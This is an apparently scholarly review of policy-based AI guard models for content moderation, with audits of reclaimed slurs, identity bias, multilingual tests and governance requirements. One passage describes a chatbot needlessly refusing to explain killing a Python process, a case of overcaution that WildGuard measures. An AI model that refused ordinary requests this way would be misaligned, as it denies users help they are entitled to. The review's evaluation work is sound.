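Llama Guard's instructions also specify whether to judge the user or the chatbot. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from a zoo. Only the answer is unsafe, under the category of criminal planning. To make the model follow the list of categories it receives, the team sometimes removed the violated category from a training example and changed the label to "safe".

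WildGuard's refusal flag lets a developer count unnecessary refusals, which a harm score can't show. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. If a chatbot refuses because it can't help with violence, its answer is harmless but doesn't help the user.

These systems still depend on people's labels. Three raters judged each of ShieldGemma's mostly machine-written examples, and the majority vote set the label. Meta's own testers labelled Llama Guard's data. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to label many of WildGuard's examples, then compared 500 of them with human majority votes. GPT-4 agreed with people on 95 percent of judgments about refusals but only 82 percent of judgments about harmful answers. A model trained on such labels learns some of GPT-4's mistakes.

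### One sentence under two policies

A policy-based guard model lets whoever writes the policy define toxicity, whereas Perspective's users could choose a threshold but not the definition. HateCheck includes the sentence "We fought hard for queer rights" as a harmless use of a reclaimed slur. The example below applies ShieldGemma's calculation to this sentence, using invented probabilities.

| Policy | P(Yes) | P(No) | Score | Verdict at 0.5 |
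|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text must not contain slurs for a protected group. | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.8 | Violation |
| The text must not demean people because of a protected characteristic. | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.1 | No violation |

Both verdicts are correct if the reader of the first policy counts "queer" as a slur. They differ because the model judged the same sentence under two different policies.

Meta's policies have differed in much the same way. The original Llama Guard policy listed statements that "contain slurs" among the violations. Llama Guard 3 instead defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people because of their personal characteristics, which would allow an affectionate or proud use of a slur. ShieldGemma has two policy wordings in the same document. The published policy lists racial slurs as an example of hate speech but permits positive references to a protected group,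 while the shorter policy in its training instructions mentions neither. A platform's choice between the two could therefore change which posts count as hateful.

### An audit with reclaimed slurs

A clear policy helps only if the model applies it correctly. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested this with slurs reclaimed by the groups they target. They used 300 social media posts, 100 each for the n-word, an anti-gay slur (the "f-word") and a slur for women (the "b-word"). At least five annotators from the relevant community had judged each post. The annotators were asked to assume that the poster belonged to the group and to say whether the slur expressed pride, was friendly use within the group, or was neither.

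Chance and Chang combined the first two answers as "reclaimed" and treated "neither" as "derogatory". By majority vote, about 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed. They then tested four moderation systems (ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation) and four general-purpose models (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and a Llama model trained on real chatbot conversations, which they call WildChat). Their baseline was Perspective, with a threshold of 0.7 on its identity-attack score.

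They measured agreement with the annotators' majority by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does. A program that called every post reclaimed would match the majority 59 percent of the time, but chance would produce the same agreement, so its kappa would be 0. The systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs and were highest for the b-word. For the n-word, nearly every system had a negative kappa, and the best, Llama 3.1, reached only 0.04.

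Chance and Chang describe agreement as often below chance. But with 100 posts per slur, a kappa near 0 has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so small negative values are compatible with no relationship. The results support the conclusion that these systems couldn't recognise reclaimed uses of the n-word, but they don't show that the systems reliably gave the opposite label.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one as a harmful request. Its accuracy was 37 percent, and its F1 score for reclaimed posts was 0. Llama Guard 3 was less extreme, but it also flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates, almost always as hate. That contradicts a plain reading of its policy, since a friendly use of a slur doesn't demean anyone. Perspective ranked near the bottom, so replacing it wouldn't necessarily make things worse for these communities.

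General-purpose models did not consistently outperform specialised ones, although the researchers had expected them to. ShieldGemma beat Gemma 2, WildChat beat WildGuard, and Llama Guard 3 beat Llama 3.1 by only 0.01 in F1. How a post was classified therefore depended heavily on which product a platform chose.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The systems performed different tasks. The general-purpose models chose between "reclaimed" and "derogatory", but Llama Guard returns "safe" or "unsafe", and WildGuard classifies whether a request is harmful. Chance and Chang counted "unsafe" and "harmful" as derogatory, so a system that flagged a post for its sexual content would be marked wrong if the post reclaimed a slur, even if the slur had played no part in the flag. WildGuard was also built to classify requests to a chatbot, not social media posts. Its result is good evidence that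 a platform shouldn't use it to classify such posts, but weaker evidence about how it handles conversations with chatbots.

The audit reports written labels and explanations from Omni-Moderation, but OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a model that returns flags and category scores. A developer can request these scores alongside text from a separate generative model. The labels and explanations therefore probably came from a generative model, which would explain why they resembled GPT-4o's so closely.

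The category scores are more direct evidence about OpenAI's moderation model. Many posts with reclaimed slurs had hate or harassment scores higher than the share of annotators who called them derogatory, while many derogatory uses of the b-word had hate scores near zero. However, a gap between a harassment score and the share of people who see a slur as derogatory isn't always an error.

The annotators assumed that each author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt for the general-purpose models did not include that assumption. Someone who reads an unsigned post with the n-word may reasonably judge it differently from someone who assumes that its author is Black. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from missing context, although a real moderation system would often lack that context too.

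All the posts were in English, and combining the annotators' votes hid their disagreements. The binary label also removed a distinction that the annotators could make between an insult from one member of a group to another and an attack from outside the group.

### What added definitions changed

Chance and Chang then gave the general-purpose models a longer prompt with definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. For ShieldGemma, they added to its policy a statement that reclaimed language isn't a violation. F1 rose for GPT-4o, Gemma 2, ShieldGemma and the system labelled Omni-Moderation, but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. Gemma 2 improved most consistently, correcting more labels than it newly got wrong for each of the three slurs.

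Besides changing the definitions, the longer prompt asked the model to act as an expert in sociolinguistics instead of a moderation assistant, and to assume that the author belonged to the group. The experiment can't show which change helped. A fairer test would add the assumption about the author first and the definitions afterwards.

ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but labeling every post as reclaimed would have scored about 0.74, with a precision of 0.59 and perfect recall.

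The change in ShieldGemma's scores helps to explain the gain:

| Posts | Average change for reclaimed posts | Average change for derogatory posts |
|---|---|---|
| All three slurs | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| N-word | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| B-word | −0.02 | −0.05 |

For the n-word, the added sentence lowered the scores of reclaimed and derogatory posts by nearly the same amount. This made the model more lenient in general, so more reclaimed posts passed, but more attacks could pass too. For the b-word, the sentence lowered the scores of derogatory posts more than those of reclaimed ones, the opposite of its intended effect.

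Chance and Chang conclude that the amendment didn't help ShieldGemma distinguish reclaimed uses of slurs from derogatory ones. There is some doubt about this, because the average score across all slurs fell twice as far for reclaimed posts as for derogatory ones. Comparing the AUC before and after the amendment would show whether ShieldGemma had become better at ranking derogatory posts above reclaimed ones.

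The definitions had a clearer effect on the models' explanations. Words from the prompt such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion" became common, and "reclamatory" appeared often even when a model had judged a post derogatory. Without the definitions, the models had more often pointed to features of the post, such as emojis and hashtags. A model can repeat the policy's wording in an explanation for either verdict, so a moderator who reads one might wrongly conclude that the model applied the policy carefully.

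The longer prompt also defined eight contexts in which someone might use a slur, such as quoting it or discussing its history. Gemma 2's accuracy at identifying the context rose from 25 to 41 percent, while WildChat's fell from 28 to 5 percent, well below the 12.5 percent expected from random guessing. With the longer prompt, WildChat assigned almost every post to one of just three contexts. Because the same policy can make one model more accurate and another less so, a developer who changes models needs to test the policy again.

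### Tests with dialect, identity and other languages

Language-model judges' verdicts can also depend on who seems to be speaking. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to texts and checked whether four language models changed their verdicts on hate speech. Some signs were explicit, and others were features of a dialect. The ethnicities were British, Indian, Singaporean, Jamaican and African American. The models changed some of their verdicts, and the frequency of changes varied by ethnicity.

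A changed verdict is sometimes correct. Information about the speaker can make a reclaimed slur easier to interpret, and the annotators in Chance and Chang's audit needed it. But a model shouldn't change its judgment of a plain insult because the speaker uses Jamaican grammar. Tests of this kind need to separate texts whose meaning depends on the speaker from other texts.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) varies the target instead of the speaker, putting seven groups into the same 421 HateCheck sentence patterns. It compares the error rate for each group with the average for the other six. If a judge missed 20 percent of attacks on women and an average of 12 percent of the same attacks on the other groups, the excess error for women would be 8 percentage points. Because the sentence patterns are the same for every group, their wording can't explain the gap. The paper reports that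 language-model classifiers don't apply the same standard across groups.

Developers have tried to prevent this during training. Zeng and colleagues swapped identity terms in ShieldGemma's training texts and kept the original labels, but they warn that changing the group may still change the verdict. OpenAI filled templates with either a demographic group or an object such as "black blanket", which produced hateful and harmless versions of similar sentences. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* reports that 69,000 such examples raised an earlier model's score on hateful content, which combines precision and recall across thresholds, from 0.417 to 0.551. This is the company's own result, and a higher average doesn't show that every group benefited.

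*Lost in Moderation*, a 2025 audit of commercial moderation services, found that they still often misjudged texts because of identity terms such as "gay". They flagged too many uses of reclaimed terms and too many replies to hate speech, and they missed implicit hate.

The best evidence directly comparing guard models with an older kind of classifier comes from Sabadin and colleagues. They tested the guard models PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard (in two sizes) and a multilingual toxicity classifier in eleven languages. The table shows how many harmless sentences resembling hate each system flagged, and how much hate without slurs or swear words it missed. The Hindi sentences were written in the Latin alphabet.

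| System | English: flagged, missed | Arabic: flagged, missed | Hindi: flagged, missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | 52%, 42% | 44%, 52% | 58%, 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 26%, 9% | 29%, 63% | 20%, 77% |
| PolyGuard | 61%, 1% | 69%, 16% | 57%, 40% |

In English, Qwen3Guard was better than the classifier in both respects. The AUC for ranking hateful sentences above harmless ones was 0.84 for Qwen3Guard and 0.87 for PolyGuard, compared with 0.52 for the classifier, barely better than chance. This is the best reason to expect progress from guard models. In Hindi, however, both guard models had an AUC of 0.54 and the classifier had 0.64, so replacing the classifier could leave a platform's Hindi-speaking users less protected.

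The guard models were again working outside their intended task, since their developers built them to judge requests to chatbots under broad safety policies. HateCheck has also been public since 2021, so the models may have seen some of its sentences in training, which would inflate their scores.

### When judges disagree

Two guard models can flag very different numbers of the same chatbot's answers. In Beniwal and Singh's detoxification study, PolyGuard flagged about ten times as many of the unedited TinyLlama's answers as Llama Guard did, so a developer could make the model look far safer just by choosing Llama Guard as the judge. The two guard models use different categories and training data, so neither figure is necessarily wrong, but a report that gives only one of them is hard to interpret.

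The same guard model can produce very different results depending on how a researcher counts its verdicts. Qwen3Guard has a category, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. When Sabadin and colleagues counted only "unsafe" as a flag, the smaller version flagged between 40 and 50 percent of harmless text that resembled harmful text in ten languages. Counting "controversial" as well raised this to between 78 and 85 percent.

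Asking a model to judge the same post repeatedly doesn't necessarily make its verdict more reliable, because a model can be consistently wrong. In Chance and Chang's audit, three of the general-purpose models wrote essentially identical explanations each time they judged the same post. Explanations from different models were also very similar, with an average similarity above 0.9 on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1, even though the models' verdicts often differed. Similar wording is therefore even weaker evidence that a verdict is right than agreement between repeated runs.

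### The case for editing the policy

Policy-based moderation has an advantage when a platform's rules change, because an operator can update the system by editing the policy document. A conventional classifier learns a definition from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the definition means relabelling the data and retraining the classifier. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, says this can take months, by which time people may have found new forms of abuse.

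Willner describes building a tool to block requests to undress or sexualise real people in photographs. He wrote a description, supplied real examples from X, and had a working version in about an hour. The tool was meant to catch both coded and direct requests but allow requests for new images of fictional characters. It ran on CoPE, an open model with 9 billion parameters that his company trained to follow the policy it receives instead of a built-in definition of harm.

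Willner co-founded the company that develops this system, and he had tested it on only one dataset. He expects its accuracy to be somewhat lower on others. But the argument for the approach doesn't depend on that result, because someone who notices that a policy allows a new kind of abuse can add a sentence to it the same afternoon, then check whether the change works.

In Chance and Chang's audit, adding a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy improved the model's F1 but also made it more lenient towards attacks. An operator who tested only reclaimed posts would have called the edit a success. People can now revise a policy faster than they can collect enough labelled examples to test it, so collecting test data may become the slowest part of the process.

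The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Willner claims success only for categories on which people can reasonably agree, and admits that a rule such as "this feels creepy" may not work. A request to undress someone in a photograph usually contains enough information to decide, but a post with a reclaimed slur may not show who wrote it, and no wording of the policy can supply that information. Chance and Chang therefore recommend sending such cases to human reviewers and involving the affected communities in writing the rules.

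The audit's claim that some guard models can't be steered needs qualification. It concludes that Llama Guard 3's decisions can't be corrected through the prompt, but it tested the model only with its standard policy. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains that developers can adapt the model's behaviour by rewriting the category descriptions. The audit doesn't show whether an exception for reclaimed slurs would have helped. It also left out CoPE, which would have been a good test of whether training a model to follow policies solves the problem.

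### Ten requirements for a successor

A system that moderates posts well could still be a poor instrument for research. Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for a successor to Perspective, five technical and five about governance. They briefly apply these requirements to existing systems and conclude that none has both a properly recorded version and a clearly stated construct. The table extends their assessment with evidence from the developers' documents and the audits.

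| Requirement | Open guard models | OpenAI's endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility: a fixed, citable version | Possible if users record the model, policy and settings | A dated version exists, but OpenAI controls access to it |
| Validity: a stated construct and its limits | The policy states it, but each policy needs its own test | Fixed categories |
| Context: speaker, target and conversation | Some read a conversation, but not who the speakers are | No structured information about the speaker |
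| Uncertainty: scores that reflect human agreement | Not met | Not met |
| Languages: separate results for each | Varies by model | A general claim of improvement across 40 languages |
| Independence from companies and from the models under test | Partly met | Not met |
| Transparency: open weights, data and annotation rules | WildGuard publishes its weights and data, Llama Guard only its weights | Not met |
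| Legitimacy: a definition made with affected communities | Llama Guard 3 uses a standard written by a broad working group | OpenAI sets the categories |
| Accountability: regular outside audits and published fixes | Outsiders can audit the models, but no one has to respond | Outsiders can test only what the service returns |
| Sustainability: no dependence on one funder | Copies survive, but maintenance may not | Depends on OpenAI |

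Hartmann and colleagues criticise OpenAI for offering only a "latest" version that can change without notice. OpenAI's *Moderations* also lists a dated version from September 2024, so researchers can name the model behind a result, which is an improvement on Perspective's unnumbered updates. But if OpenAI withdraws the dated version, outside researchers can no longer run it, whereas anyone with a copy of an open guard model can repeat a test years later.

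The cited version of a guard model has to include its policy. A paper that reports only "Llama Guard 3" leaves out the definition of harm, because a developer may have rewritten the categories. Hartmann and colleagues point out that researchers currently track prompts no more carefully than Perspective's developers tracked models. They recommend following EleutherAI's evaluation software, in which each test has a version number that changes whenever an edit affects the results.

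Their claim that guard models improve the handling of context seems too generous. They base it on the policy in the prompt, but a policy supplies a definition without information about who is speaking to whom. Llama Guard and WildGuard read a user's request along with the answer, which helps with chatbots but wouldn't help with a message like Sabadin and colleagues' "don't tell your mum about our chats", where the harm depends on who sent it. Supplying that information would require collecting more personal data, often about children or members of vulnerable groups, as Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge.

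Guard models' scores don't meet the requirement on uncertainty either. A ShieldGemma score of 0.8 means that "Yes" received 80 percent of the probability shared by "Yes" and "No", not that 80 percent of people would see a violation. Its training labels were majority votes, which don't show how divided the raters were. A developer could instead train a guard model on the share of raters who saw a violation.

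Independence is hard to achieve even with open models. Meta and Google build guard models on their own language models, and WildGuard's training data includes some labels produced by GPT-4. A developer who trains a chatbot to score well on Llama Guard and then evaluates it with Llama Guard creates the same circularity that made Perspective's scores hard to interpret.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't fund its maintenance, and someone still has to update the policies and test sets as language changes. Hartmann and colleagues point to Dynabench, a platform for testing language models that Meta handed to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it. They ask Jigsaw to hand over Perspective in a similar way or support a successor, and at least to release Perspective's model versions and annotation guidelines. They also want three academic associations to set up a permanent working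 group with its own funding, but they haven't estimated what the group would cost.
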